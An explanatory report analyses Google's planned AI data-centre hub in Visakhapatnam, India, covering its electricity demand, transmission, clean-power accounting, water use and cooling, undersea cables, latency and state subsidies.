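Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $10 Bn in Building 1 GW Data-Centre Cluster* reports that Google's subsidiary Raiden requested 2,091 megawatts in its 2025 proposal, far more than one gigawatt. The request was for 929 megawatts at Tarluvada, 697 at Rambilli and 465 at Adavivaram. The environmental clearances of April 2026 matched that plan. The News Minute reports a combined requirement of 1,626 megawatts for Tarluvada and Rambilli, the sum of the two earlier figures. Adavivaram has since grown to 512 megawatts, bringing the total to 2,138.

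Cooling alone can't explain the difference. If the hub held 1,000 megawatts of computers, the 2,138 megawatts requested would imply a PUE of 2.1, which is worse than the least efficient figure in Mongabay-India's range. Some of the request is probably spare supply to keep a campus running when one of its connections fails, and some may be for later expansion.

The capacity of the diesel generators fits the announced gigawatt quite well. The News Minute counts more than 350 generators at Tarluvada and Rambilli, with a capacity of about 971.5 megawatts. Human Rights Forum's *Adavivaram data center SEAC has no jurisdiction*, a letter of objection to the state's expert committee, gives another 279 megawatts for Adavivaram. Operators usually buy enough backup for the computers and their cooling, so the total of about 1,250 megawatts would support 1,000 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.25.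 Google could still install more computers if it left some AI training without backup, since a training run can restart after a power cut.

The requests also make it doubtful that the three sites could hold 2.5 gigawatts of computers. Tarluvada's papers describe a one-gigawatt data centre, but 929 megawatts is too little to run a gigawatt of computers, even before counting the power needed to cool them.

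### Lines and substations

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because less is lost as heat in the wires. Substations then lower the voltage in stages. APTRANSCO, the state's transmission company, plans a network of 765, 400 and 220-kilovolt lines around Visakhapatnam, with a new 400/220-kilovolt substation for the data centres at Rambilli. The PTI story *Andhra Pradesh plans 15 GW transmission network for data centres* (Telangana Today, June 2026) reports that APTRANSCO will build similar works for Tarluvada and Mudasarlova, the village beside the Adavivaram site.

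The state is planning for much more than Google's project. APTRANSCO lists 16 data-centre projects in the region, whose computers would draw 9.1 gigawatts and whose total demand would reach nearly 15 gigawatts by the mid-2030s. Constant demand at that level would use 131 billion kilowatt-hours a year, well over what the whole state uses today. IT minister Nara Lokesh later told the state assembly, in August, that the chief minister had capped data centres at 6.5 gigawatts and that the government had already allocated all of it, according to Telangana Today's *Andhra govt allays fears over data centres affecting water supply to Vizag* (2026). Either APTRANSCO is planning for projects that the government does not intend to allow, or the two totals cover different things.

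Another large substation, at Pendurthi, may affect the hub's opening date. Pendurthi is one of the places in APTRANSCO's data-centre network. The substation is part of a transmission project that Adani Energy Solutions won in July 2026, mainly for hydrogen and ammonia plants. AskFuzz's *Adani Energy wins 8,500 cr Andhra transmission project*, a summary of ANI's coverage, reports that it will also serve new data centres in the area. The contract allows 30 months, until about January 2029.

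That is slightly later than Google's target of late 2028. The first phase could open without Pendurthi if the existing grid has a few hundred megawatts of spare capacity, but there is no public information on whether it does. The head of a data-centre firm in Bengaluru told Rajshekhar that India's grid can easily support many 100-megawatt sites, but that "1GW is hard" and would require rebuilding part of the network.

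AI sites can also strain even a grid with enough capacity. Shalu Agarwal of the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian think tank, told Mongabay-India that their electricity demand rises and falls with the computing work and is less predictable than that of ordinary data centres. Sudden changes in demand can disturb the grid's frequency, which operators have to keep almost constant. Batteries can smooth out these changes, so some storage on the campuses would be useful even if all the hub's power came from coal.

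### A licence to buy its own power

Raiden originally planned to buy electricity from the local distribution companies, as most large customers do. Power Line's *Google secures discom licence for Vizag data centre hub* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the state cabinet approved a distribution licence for the hub, the first in Andhra Pradesh for a private company. The licence lets Google buy power directly from generators and distribute it to its own buildings.

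The licence comes from a new state policy for data centres with a connected load of at least 300 megawatts, which a developer can reach by combining several sites. Business Today's *Will AP govt's power distribution licence to Google data center impact legacy* (2026) reports that the holder can supply only its own data centres, within an area that the state's electricity regulator approves. According to Power Peak Digest, the holder can buy power from any lawful source, including renewable plants under private contracts.

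The policy allows clean power but does not appear to require it. Google could buy electricity from a new solar park, an existing coal station or both. The Adani Group, whose company Adani Power India is one of the project's notified partners, owns one of India's largest fleets of coal-fired plants. No supply contract between Adani and the hub is public.

The licence could also leave other customers worse off. E.A.S. Sarma, a retired senior civil servant who opposes the project, told The News Minute that the state's distributors would lose the revenue from supplying it. Large businesses in India usually pay more for electricity than it costs to supply them, and the surplus helps hold down rates for farmers and poor households. A customer of Google's size would normally contribute a lot to that surplus. Chavaly, who has worked in the railways and finance ministries, calls the licence "bold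 and quick" in *Andhra's Data Centre Policy* (2026) but warns that work on water, grid stability and enforcement has to catch up.

### Clean power by the year and by the hour

Google promises new clean energy projects in Visakhapatnam that go beyond what regulations require. Google's Alexander Smith repeated the promise to AFP in October 2026 without giving a capacity or a date (Gulf News, *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests*, 2026).

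Google's existing clean-energy contracts in India are small compared with the hub's electricity needs. Google's *Advancing clean electricity on India’s grid* mentions partnerships for 186 megawatts of wind and solar in several states. The largest known partnership, with the developer CleanMax, covers 66 megawatts of solar in Rajasthan and 59.4 megawatts of wind in Karnataka, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google inks three PPAs across the US and India*. If the 186 megawatts averages 30% of full output, it will produce about 0.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 6% of what the hub would use at full power. Google could also count that electricity toward its cloud regions in Mumbai and the Delhi area.

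Google also has a deal with the developer ReNew covering a 150-megawatt solar project in Rajasthan. Argus Media reports that the deal is for the project's "environmental attributes". Google can count the clean power in its accounts, while the electricity itself goes elsewhere. This is probably the solar agreement that Google describes in its post as a way to deal with supply-chain emissions. If so, none of it should count towards the hub.

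Whether the hub counts as running on clean power will depend partly on Google's accounting method. Under the looser method, Google would buy as much renewable electricity each year as the hub consumes, regardless of when it is generated. The stricter method requires clean power to be generated in the same hour that the computers use it.

Take a hub that draws a steady gigawatt and buys the output of five gigawatts of solar panels. Panels that average 20% of their maximum output would generate:

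5 gigawatts × 20% × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours

The solar panels would generate as much electricity in a year as the hub uses, so Google could describe the hub as running on 100% renewable energy. But they would produce far more than a gigawatt at midday and nothing at night. Without storage, they would cover the hub for perhaps ten hours a day, and other plants would supply the rest, nearly 60% of its electricity. Much of that would come from coal, which generates most of Andhra Pradesh's power.

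Google is already a leader in the stricter method. S&P Global (2026) describes Google's purchases of certificates that record the hour and place a plant generated each unit of clean power. In 2020 Google set a goal of running on carbon-free energy every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. It has not announced an hourly target for Visakhapatnam, and a promise to add clean capacity "to the local grid" could mean either method.

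### When the sun and wind fall short

The Bengaluru executive who spoke to Rajshekhar also estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre running on solar alone would need about five gigawatts of panels, plus storage. To get through a 14-hour gap in sunlight, the hub would need batteries that hold about 14 gigawatt-hours. At rough recent prices of $500,000 per megawatt of solar and $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage, the cost would be:

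5,000 megawatts × $500,000 = $2.5 billion

14 million kilowatt-hours × $100 = $1.4 billion

The total of $3.9 billion is almost twice the $2 billion for renewables in the July 2025 plan. The panels would cover some 20,000 to 25,000 acres, compared with about 600 for the campuses. Gutta Rohith of the Human Rights Forum (HRF) told Mongabay-India that solar parks for such data centres would take thousands of acres. Adding wind power would reduce both the land and the batteries needed, since wind often blows at night and is strongest in the monsoon, when clouds weaken solar output. But even with a good mix of the two, batteries sized for overnight use could not cover some cloudy, windless days.

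The state plans to add supply for those hours, though not specifically for Google. In September 2026 its energy department announced that it would procure 1,600 megawatts of new thermal power and set up more than 2,000 megawatts of battery and pumped storage (Ilyas, 2026, *AP Unveils Master Plan To Boost Energy Sector*). Thermal power in India is nearly always coal-fired. Pumped storage uses spare electricity to move water uphill and recovers it later by letting the water run down through turbines. If 2,000 megawatts of storage lasted four hours at full output, it could carry the hub's one-gigawatt load for only eight hours, and the rest of the state would want that power on the same evenings.

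Nuclear reactors could supply electricity day and night, and the state plans to build six of 1.2 gigawatts each, according to an AFP story in The New Indian Express. Reactors take many years to build, so these can't supply the first phase and are unlikely to help before the early 2030s.

Google will therefore probably rely on the ordinary grid for part of its supply in the first years. If all 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours came from India's average mix, which emits about 0.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the hub would cause about 6 million tonnes of emissions a year. Rajshekhar notes that Google chose natural gas to power a 933-megawatt data centre in Texas, with emissions of up to 4.5 million tons a year.

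Adavivaram's backup diesel generators would burn 110,000 litres an hour if all of them ran, according to HRF's reading of the application. They should run for only a few hours a year, during tests and power cuts, so they will add little to the hub's total emissions. Fuel storage and exhaust fumes are more serious local concerns. HRF objects that the application describes the diesel as non-hazardous and "in small quantities". The Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6500MW AI data centre push activists raise concerns over environmental impact* reports that a speaker at a September meeting in the city also questioned the diesel storage and wanted independent checks of the environmental data.

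### Who pays for the power lines

Google has committed to "fully fund dedicated transmission infrastructure" for the hub, The New Indian Express reported on 2 December 2026. In October, Smith described the commitment more broadly, saying that Google "fully funds the cost of required power infrastructure upgrades". The difference matters because much of the equipment the hub relies on will not be dedicated to it.

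A dedicated line runs from a substation to a campus and serves nobody else. If Google pays for the line, other customers do not have to. But the power first has to cross the shared high-voltage network. Users normally pay for that network's construction, upkeep and staff through transmission charges, which Andhra Pradesh has waived for the project.

Because of the waiver, other electricity customers will have to cover Google's share of the network's cost, or the state will have to pay it from taxes. A senior executive in the battery industry made the same argument to Rajshekhar, predicting that distributors would have to invest in new lines and that the costs "will get socialised". Google's promise answers this concern for the dedicated lines but does not cover the shared network, and Smith's broader version of the promise is hard to reconcile with the waiver.

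Neither Google nor the state has published a list of the works that count as dedicated. The Rambilli substation, for example, is meant to serve a cluster of data centres, so Google might pay for all of it, a share based on its load, or only the last stretch of line. The Adani Group has also promised to co-invest in transmission with Google, and would presumably recover its money through its charges to the hub.

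Ireland's experience suggests that data centres could raise household electricity bills. They use 22% of the country's electricity, and Rajshekhar cites an estimate that they added an average of €360 to household bills between 2015 and 2023. Google's one gigawatt would take a smaller share of Andhra Pradesh's electricity, but the 6.5 gigawatts that the state has allocated would take a much larger share unless total supply grows quickly.

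### The Energy Impact Program

On 1 December 2026 Google announced that it would fund an Energy Impact Program in Andhra Pradesh for three years. It will pay for battery storage, working with APEPDCL, the electricity distributor for the Visakhapatnam area, and the Centre of Excellence for Energy Transition in the city. Colleges and other institutions will train people to run solar and battery systems. Google also plans to support clean energy schemes that lower electricity bills.

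Batteries on the distributor's network can help ordinary customers. They charge when power is plentiful, usually around midday, and discharge in the evening, when people come home and demand peaks. APEPDCL can then buy less of the expensive evening power and may be able to delay upgrading some of its equipment.

Google has not given a budget for the programme or a size for the batteries, so their effect cannot yet be judged. A 100 megawatt-hour battery would be a substantial project for a local distributor, but it could run a one-gigawatt hub for only six minutes. The programme is better seen as help for the surrounding area than as part of the hub's own supply. If Google uses its licence to stop buying from APEPDCL, the batteries would partly make up for the distributor's lost business. The three-year programme ends in about December 2029, roughly a year after the hub's first phase is due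 to open.

### Cooling with water or with air

In evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat from the computers and some of it evaporates, carrying the heat away. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way evaporates about 1.5 litres of water. Evaporation leaves behind salts that would clog the equipment, so operators also have to drain some of the water regularly.

Air cooling works more like a car radiator. A liquid or refrigerant carries heat away from the computers, and fans blow outside air over coils to remove it. The liquid can circulate in a closed loop for years. Agarwal of Sify told Mongabay-India that Indian data centres have been moving to closed-loop systems for more than a decade. Google calls its design for Visakhapatnam "advanced air cooling" and has not published the details. The term refers to how the heat finally leaves the building, so the design could still include liquid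 pipes running to the chips, which many AI computers need.

Air cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity. A radiator can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, as evaporation can, so on a hot day an air-cooled site has to run compressors, like those in a household air conditioner, as well as its fans. If that raised the PUE from 1.2 to 1.3, a site with a gigawatt of computers would draw an extra 100 megawatts, or nearly 0.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power. The increase may be smaller in Visakhapatnam than in a desert, because evaporation works less well in humid coastal air.

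Some of the water saved by air cooling would be offset by extra use at power stations. India limits most inland coal plants to between 3 and 3.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At 3 litres, generating the extra electricity for air cooling would use about 2.6 billion litres a year, much less than air cooling could save by avoiding evaporation. Generating all of the hub's electricity at such plants would use about 26 billion litres a year. The choice of power supply could therefore affect India's rivers more than the choice of cooling, even if it didn't affect Visakhapatnam's reservoirs.

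### How much water evaporative cooling would have used

Mongabay-India gives a range for data centres of zero to more than 2.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At 2.5 litres, a gigawatt running all year would use:

2.5 litres × 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours = 21.9 billion litres

That is 60 million litres a day, or about 22 billion a year. All of Google's data centres worldwide consumed about 31 billion litres in 2024, so 2.5 litres is probably too high for a Google site.

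Other estimates are lower. Lokesh, the minister who defends the project, told the assembly that 6.5 gigawatts of data centres would need about 3 TMC (thousand million cubic feet), or 85 billion litres, of water a year with current technology. This is about 13 billion litres per gigawatt, close to the 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour that evaporation requires. In The Free Press Journal's *How can Andhra provide millions of gallons a day when local reservoirs*, Sarma, the project's best-known critic on water use, gives a much lower estimate of 2.7 to 4.1 million gallons a day for a one-gigawatt site, or 10 to 16 million litres if these are American gallons.

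| | Million litres a day | Billion litres a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW at 2.5 litres per kWh | 60 | 21.9 |
| 1 GW at Lokesh's rate | 36 | 13.1 |
| 1 GW by Sarma's estimate | 10–16 | 3.7–5.7 |
| Fresh water in the papers for all three campuses | 0.7 | 0.25 |

Lokesh also argued that a one-gigawatt thermal power plant uses nearly ten times as much water as a data centre. That doesn't fit the 3 TMC estimate. Ten times 13 billion litres is 130 billion, about five times what India's limits allow a coal plant to use. The ratio is closer to two. A data centre also needs electricity from a power plant, so its water use adds to the plant's.

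### The water in the approval papers

The clearances for Tarluvada and Rambilli list a combined 501,000 litres of water a day, of which 446,000 is fresh and the rest recycled, according to The News Minute. The supply would come from the state's rural water department. Adavivaram would use 307,000 litres a day, including 246,000 of fresh water from the rural supply, according to HRF's letter. Those figures come from the application and may differ from the clearance that followed in June. Together, the three campuses would use about 692,000 litres of fresh water a day.

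The Adavivaram figure is plausible for a 512-megawatt site with air cooling. The application lists the water for domestic use, toilet flushing and gardening, which are roughly the uses that remain when cooling needs no steady supply. In May, HRF called the figure "implausible by orders of magnitude" for a site of that size, which would be true if it used evaporative cooling.

HRF's other complaint about the papers is stronger, because the environmental plan for Adavivaram did not describe a cooling system. Smith later told AFP that the water assessment had shaped the choice of cooling "from the outset", so the companies could have described the cooling system in the application. Mongabay-India found a similar gap at Tarluvada, where the clearance does not disclose how much water the site will use in operation. The News Minute's totals may therefore be incomplete, but no published document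 supports the much larger volumes that critics feared.

The small volume provides some protection if Google changes its mind, because a campus with permission for a few hundred thousand litres a day could not switch to evaporative cooling without a new source of water. The state may soon create one. Lokesh promised data centres dedicated pipelines, with water from the industrial share of the Polavaram dam project on the Godavari river. The state's data-centre policy also proposes cooling with seawater. Google has not publicly asked for either, and other companies' sites may need them more. But if a pipeline reached the campuses, only Google's promise and the terms of the clearances would prevent the company from using the water.

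### Google's water promises

Official data support Google's finding that the local watershed is under pressure. Mongabay-India reports that Visakhapatnam district has the least available groundwater of any district in the state, at 2.12 TMC as of April 2026. Lokesh expects data centres to need 3 TMC, which is more than that, so the state has to bring water from elsewhere.

For fresh water used for purposes other than cooling, Google cites its goal of replenishing 120% of what it consumes by 2030. Replenishment means paying for projects that return or save water, such as restoring wetlands or repairing leaks. Applied to the 692,000 litres a day in the papers, the goal would require about 830,000 litres a day, a modest amount for a company of Google's size. But the goal covers Google's operations as a whole, so the company could meet it while returning less water to Visakhapatnam than it takes,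 if it returned more elsewhere.

A local watershed management plan, which Google announced at the groundbreaking with Sponge Collaborative, could close that gap. The plan aims to deal with water stress and protect the coast near the campuses. It includes restoring ecosystems and providing drinking water through reverse-osmosis plants, which filter out salt and other impurities, and "Water ATMs", machines that dispense clean water. The post does not say how much water the plan will restore. Residents could check the promise if Google published how much water each campus takes and returns each year.

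### Mudasarlova and the other objections

Opponents raised the issue of water as soon as Google announced the hub. The News Minute's *HRF challenges legality of Adani Google Vizag data centre demands immediate stop* quotes HRF's October 2025 warning that data centres of this scale consume billions of litres a year, and that the project would divert water from residents of an area already short of it. Rajshekhar notes that the city runs short of water every summer. AFP saw a campaign poster with the message that people "cannot drink data".

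Air cooling removes most of the basis for that objection. The remaining demand is small for a city, though it could matter in the villages that share the supply. At 55 litres per person a day, the national standard for rural households, 692,000 litres a day would serve about 12,600 people. The state could avoid competition with the villages by supplying the campuses with treated wastewater or industrial water instead.

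The dispute over the Mudasarlova reservoir is about drainage. Human Rights Forum's *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova* puts the Adavivaram site 120 metres from the reservoir, a source of the city's drinking water. The group argues that levelling and building on the site could change how rain drains off the slope and how much soaks into the ground. It objects that the clearance does not address runoff, groundwater recharge or the catchment.

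None of this depends on the type of cooling, since an air-cooled building covers as much ground as a water-cooled one and its diesel tanks are just as close to the reservoir. Construction may be the riskiest period, because heavy rain can wash loose soil from a bare slope into the water. HRF alleges that crews had been clearing and levelling the hill since at least February 2026, four months before the clearance was granted.

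Drains, settling ponds and lined fuel stores can reduce these risks, and cities build safely near reservoirs. Whether these measures would be enough at Mudasarlova depends on the slope, the soil and the streams. HRF wants a panel of independent hydrologists to examine the site, which is a reasonable request for a drinking-water source. The study would cost very little compared with the data centre.

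Air cooling could make local noise worse. It replaces evaporating water with large banks of fans and compressors, which are noisy and run day and night. In its statement, HRF names two residential areas close to the site, Arilova and Chinna Gadhili.

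## Undersea cables and inland fibre

Google plans to bring two new undersea cables ashore at Visakhapatnam, one from South Africa and one from Singapore, and to run fibre from there to other large Indian cities. There is no good evidence that any international cable is operating at Visakhapatnam yet. Google has not published a completion date, capacity or cost for either cable, and they may not be ready when the first data centres open in late 2028.

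### How a cable reaches a data centre

An undersea cable carries data as light through thin strands of glass, which work in pairs, one strand for each direction. Cables had about four pairs in the early 2000s and can now have 24, according to *Licensing Framework and Regulatory Mechanism for Submarine Cable Landing in India* (2023), a set of recommendations from India's telecom regulator, TRAI. Several companies can share such a cable, each with its own pairs.

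Light in an undersea cable fades as it travels, so cable-makers fit amplifiers every 50 to 100 kilometres. On the coast, the cable enters a landing station, where one set of machines powers the amplifiers at 15,000 to 20,000 volts and another passes data between the cable and the land network. Operators can upgrade this equipment to send more data through the same fibre, as Sen (2026) explains in *Navigating India's Subsea Cable Governance*. From the station, ordinary fibre carries the data overland to the data centre.

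India used to require companies to keep all this equipment in the landing station. Under newer rules that Sen describes, a company can bring a cable ashore at a simple coastal building and continue it inland through "dark" fibre (strands with no transmission equipment attached) to a site with more room. Google could therefore put the equipment inside one of its campuses, though it has not said whether it will.

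### India's dependence on Mumbai and Chennai

India's 18 international cables land in five cities: Mumbai, Chennai, Kochi, Tuticorin and Thiruvananthapuram. At least 15 of them come ashore along six kilometres of Versova beach in Mumbai, by Sen's count. Singapore has 28 cables, according to *India's Stake in the Global Subsea Cable Race* (Bhatt, 2026).

Sen and Bhatt put Mumbai's share of India's international bandwidth at about 95%, which is probably too high for all traffic. Free Press Journal's *95% of India’s International Data Passes Through One Mumbai Beach* (2026) applies the figure only to traffic towards Europe, Africa and West Asia. Khaleej Times' *India's internet at risk* reports that about 40% of India's traffic does not use the link from Mumbai to Europe, most of which goes east from Chennai. On either account, Mumbai and Chennai together handle nearly all of India's international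 traffic.

One ship dragging its anchor off Versova could cut several cables at once. India would stay online because operators would reroute traffic, but connections would slow as the remaining cables filled up. According to TRAI, the share of equipped capacity in use rose from 23% at the end of 2016 to 80% at the end of 2022, leaving less room for rerouted traffic.

Repairs are also slow, averaging four to five months in Indian waters according to Sen, who mainly blames the voyage from depots in Singapore or Dubai. But Bhatt reports that ships from Singapore take days to respond to faults near India, so permits and the wait for a free ship probably cause most of the delay. A new landing area would make each repair less urgent but would not speed it up.

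Visakhapatnam is about 1,100 kilometres from Mumbai and 600 from Chennai, so an accident near either city would not damage cables landing at Visakhapatnam. But a cable from Visakhapatnam to Singapore would almost certainly pass through the Strait of Malacca, as the Chennai cables do, where one accident could damage both. The South African route avoids both the strait and the Red Sea, where three cables between Asia and Europe failed together in February 2024, so it should add more resilience than the Singapore cable.

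### The America-India Connect routes

Google set out its cable routes on 18 February 2026 in *Announcing America-India Connect and new investments to advance global AI access* (Quigley, 2026), a post by its head of network infrastructure. The programme has three new cables, each of which would join other Google-backed systems to form a longer route to the United States.

| New cable | Systems it joins | Full route |
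|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam and Chennai to South Africa | Equiano, Nuvem | around Africa to the US east coast |
| Visakhapatnam to Singapore | Bosun, Tabua | through Australia to the US west coast |
| Mumbai to Western Australia | TalayLink, Honomoana | around Australia to the US west coast |
| none | Blue, Raman, Sol | from Mumbai through the Red Sea to the US east coast |

Google also promised four "strategic fiber-optic routes" between the United States, India and the Southern Hemisphere. These are probably the four full routes in the table, although the post does not number them. The Red Sea route belongs to earlier projects, and the new cables would let Google avoid it.

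Press reports often don't distinguish between a single cable and a route that uses several. The Week's *Visakhapatnam set to become global data gateway* (2026) describes a first cable linking the city "to South Africa and the US", but the new cable ends in South Africa. To reach the US, data would then travel up the west side of Africa on the Equiano cable and cross the Atlantic on the Nuvem cable. Google's Alexander Smith told AFP, in an interview carried by Gulf News, that cables would link Visakhapatnam to Australia. According to Quigley, that connection runs through Singapore, and the direct cable to Australia starts in Mumbai.

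Reports also differ on the number of cables at Visakhapatnam. *Google to begin work on its data centre hub in Andhra Pradesh* includes three cables in the hub project. According to Capacity's *Google unveils three new subsea cables* (2026), two land at the city and the third lands on the west coast, which matches Google's post.

### Cost and timing

The cables should take up only a small part of Google's $15 billion. TRAI gives a rough price of $25,000 per kilometre. Google has not published any lengths, but distances on the map suggest about 3,500 kilometres for the Singapore cable, 9,500 for the South African one and 8,000 for the one from Mumbai to Australia:

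21,000 kilometres × $25,000 = $525 million

The price dates from 2023, and cables with many fibre pairs cost more. Even at double that price, the three cables would cost about $1 billion, or 7% of Google's $15 billion pledge.

At the end of 2022, the cables landing in India were equipped to carry a total of about 139 terabits per second, according to TRAI, which also notes that a single new cable can carry hundreds. If Google's cables have that much capacity, either one could more than double the 2022 total.

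TRAI estimates that a cable takes five to seven years to plan, build and open. If Google began planning in 2024, a year before it announced the gateway, its cables would open between 2029 and 2031. The July 2028 date in Construction Digital would leave 29 months from the February announcement. That is possible, since Google announced its Dunant cable between the United States and France in July 2018 and opened it early in 2021. But Dunant is shorter than the South African cable would be, and Indian permits add a risk of delay.

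A late cable need not delay the data centres. With enough inland fibre, Google could send international traffic overland to the existing landings in Chennai and Mumbai, though the hub would then depend on the landings that the gateway is meant to relieve.

### What already lands at Visakhapatnam

In an October 2026 story carried by New Vision, AFP called Visakhapatnam "a landing point for submarine internet cables linking the country to Singapore". Google describes its gateway there as new, which fits the other evidence better. In July 2026, Sen listed the city among the places where companies were still developing stations, not among those where India's cables land.

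AFP may have written about planned cables as if they already worked, because there are several such plans:

- Microsoft, the network company Lightstorm and the telecom operators Singtel and Tata launched a cable project linking India, Malaysia and Singapore in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Lightstorm, Microsoft, Singtel, Tata Launch India–Southeast Asia Subsea Cable* (2026). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *AP Secures Major Digital Project; Cable Landing Station At Vizag* (2026) described a Microsoft–Lightstorm cable from Visakhapatnam to Singapore, probably the same one, and gave the end of 2029 as its opening date.
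- Sify, an Indian data-centre company, plans a landing station that other operators can use, with routes to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Australia. NewsMeter's *Ground laid for 50MW AI data centre, open cable station in Vizag* reports the start of that project.
- Meta has chosen Visakhapatnam and Mumbai as the Indian landing sites for its own cable, according to TelecomTalk's *Google to Invest USD 10 Billion in Andhra Pradesh*. This is probably Project Waterworth, which Bhatt describes as more than 50,000 kilometres long.
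- The state has approved a Reliance data centre with its own landing station in neighbouring Vizianagaram district. Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh government allots 800 acres to Reliance* (2026) reports that officials still had to find a plot for the station.

Visakhapatnam would be a more resilient gateway if several companies owned cables there than if only Google did. The cables would need to come ashore at different places, though, or they could end up concentrated in one small area, as they are at Versova in Mumbai.

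### The landing station

The state has offered a plot of up to 15 acres, probably at Rambilli. That is much more land than a landing station for two cables would need, so the plot may also be meant for the data centre that Airtel plans to pair with the station.

Airtel's licence helps explain its role. When TRAI made its recommendations, only licensed international telecom operators and certain internet providers could set up a landing station. They needed permission from the telecom department and security clearances from the home and defence ministries, and had to install equipment that let the authorities intercept traffic. Sen reports that a newer permit allows large technology companies to build private networks from the sea to their campuses without a commercial telecom licence. Google may therefore need Airtel less than it would have a few years ago.

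The defence clearance could be the hardest to get at Rambilli because the navy has a submarine base nearby. Ships have to survey the seabed before laying a cable, and repair ships may need to come at short notice. Neither Google nor Airtel has announced any of these approvals for the station.

The station seemed to be at an early stage in mid-2026. On 28 June chief minister N. Chandrababu Naidu met Sunil Bharti Mittal, chairman of Airtel's parent group. Prokerala's *Chandrababu Naidu, Bharti Mittal discuss strengthening digital infrastructure* (2026), an IANS story, quotes Naidu as saying they discussed "promoting investments" in data centres and a landing station. In late August Deccan Chronicle still described Google as "planning" its cables. No report of construction at the station has appeared since.

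### Fibre to other cities

Undersea cables alone would leave the hub poorly connected to most of its Indian users, who live in cities such as Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Mumbai and Delhi. Smith told Business Standard in August that Google would run high-capacity fibre from Visakhapatnam to several of the largest cities. According to Deshmukh's summary of the interview, Smith called the design "hub and spoke", with Visakhapatnam at the centre.

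Google and Airtel, which is to build the fibre, have not named the destinations or given lengths, costs or dates. It is unclear how much of the network will be new, as Airtel already has fibre across India and could use existing lines for part of it.

The inland lines matter for international traffic too. Deshmukh lists West Asia and Europe among the markets the new cables will connect to the hub, but neither Visakhapatnam cable goes directly to West Asia. The shortest path there would be overland to Mumbai and then along the Red Sea route. Likewise, an operator in Mumbai that lost its cables would need enough fibre across the country to reach Google's new ones.

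Road crews and builders often cut buried fibre, and in a hub-and-spoke network, a city with a single line to the hub would lose its connection if that line were cut. Google would need at least two lines to each large city, on separate routes, to get the full benefit of the new landing area.

### Which services gain from nearby computers

Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. On a 3,500-kilometre cable from Visakhapatnam to Singapore, the one-way delay is:

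3,500 kilometres ÷ 200,000 kilometres per second = 0.0175 seconds

A signal takes 17.5 milliseconds to travel between Visakhapatnam and Singapore, or 35 for a request and its reply. Network equipment adds a little more. A user in Visakhapatnam would therefore save about 35 milliseconds if Google moved a service from Singapore to the hub. The saving would be much larger for a service that now runs in the United States. The round trip there takes about 250 milliseconds along the route through Singapore and Australia, a distance of perhaps 25,000 kilometres each way.

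Voice assistants and live translation benefit from the shorter distance. People usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns in a conversation, and a round trip to America takes up that whole pause, even before adding processing time. A round trip to Singapore takes up about a sixth of it, which few people would notice.

Small delays also add up when a program must finish one request before sending the next. A hundred database lookups in a row would take 3.5 seconds longer from Singapore. But someone waiting 20 seconds for a chatbot to write a long report would not notice an extra 35 milliseconds. Recorded video also gains little from a closer data centre, because the player loads the next few seconds in advance.

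Training a model near its users has almost no benefit, because training can take weeks and nobody is waiting for a reply. The chips need to be close together because they constantly exchange data, but the campus could be in Texas or Finland, and Google could then copy the trained model to India. Cable capacity matters far more for this kind of work than cable length. At one terabit per second, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would take about 2.2 hours to send, and the extra distance would add only milliseconds.

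Deccan Chronicle, without naming its source, reports that Google plans to use the hub for cloud services and for running trained models, rather than for the AI work that uses the most power. Construction Digital expects the hub to train models as well. Running models would make better use of the location, but the gain in speed would vary among users. Those near Google's existing data centres in Mumbai and the Delhi area would get slower replies from Visakhapatnam than from their local data centres. For them, the hub will help mainly if the local data centres are full and Google would otherwise send their requests abroad.

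## Public subsidies and the jobs promised in return

Andhra Pradesh has offered Google's AI hub up to Rs 22,002 crore (about $2.5 billion) in incentives, mostly as cheaper electricity. Google's usual figures suggest that the hub will need thousands of construction workers for a few years and then hundreds of permanent staff. That is very few jobs for the money, so the state's case for the incentives depends on the taxes the hub generates and the other companies it attracts. The central government has added a tax holiday for foreign cloud companies, which should help part of Google's business.

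### What the state offered

The package is in Government Order 40 of October 2025. Its overall cap is 25% of the Rs 87,520 crore at which the state valued the project, a figure that predates Google's $15 billion announcement. Measured against the $15 billion, it is about 17%. PTI's report in The Week gives most of the terms:

| Incentive | Rate | Term | Separate cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 25% off 480 acres | once | not known |
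| Stamp duty and registration | full waiver | once | not known |
| Capital subsidy | 10% of plant and machinery | 10 years | Rs 2,129 crore |
| State sales tax on construction | full refund | 10 years, or until full capacity if earlier | Rs 2,245 crore |
| State sales tax on leasing | full refund | 10 years | about Rs 1,745 crore |
| Power discount | Re 1 per unit | 10 years, plus 5 on conditions | Rs 4,800 crore |
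| Electricity duty, transmission charges, surcharge on renewable power | full waiver | 15 to 20 years | not known |
| Water | 25% off | 10 years | not known |
| Whole package | | | Rs 22,002 crore |

A unit of electricity is one kilowatt-hour. The order allows Rs 3,990 crore in refunds of sales tax (SGST, the state's half of India's goods and services tax) on construction and leasing together. After the construction refunds, about Rs 1,745 crore is left for leasing. The inclusion of leasing suggests that the state expected from the start that Google would rent some of its buildings.

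The land discount is small compared with the other subsidies, though it has drawn a lot of attention. It follows the state's Land Incentive for Tech Hubs policy of August 2025, which offers approved investors land at what The Week calls "highly concessional rates". EcoBox, the developer of Google's logistics park, is paying Rs 55 lakh an acre elsewhere in the district. At that price the 480 acres would cost Rs 264 crore, and a 25% discount would save Rs 66 crore. Stamp duty and registration, at a typical 7.5%, would come to about Rs 20 crore.

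The water discount is smaller still. The approval papers for the three campuses list about 692,000 litres of fresh water a day. Even at Rs 100 per 1,000 litres, a 25% discount would save only about Rs 6 crore over ten years.

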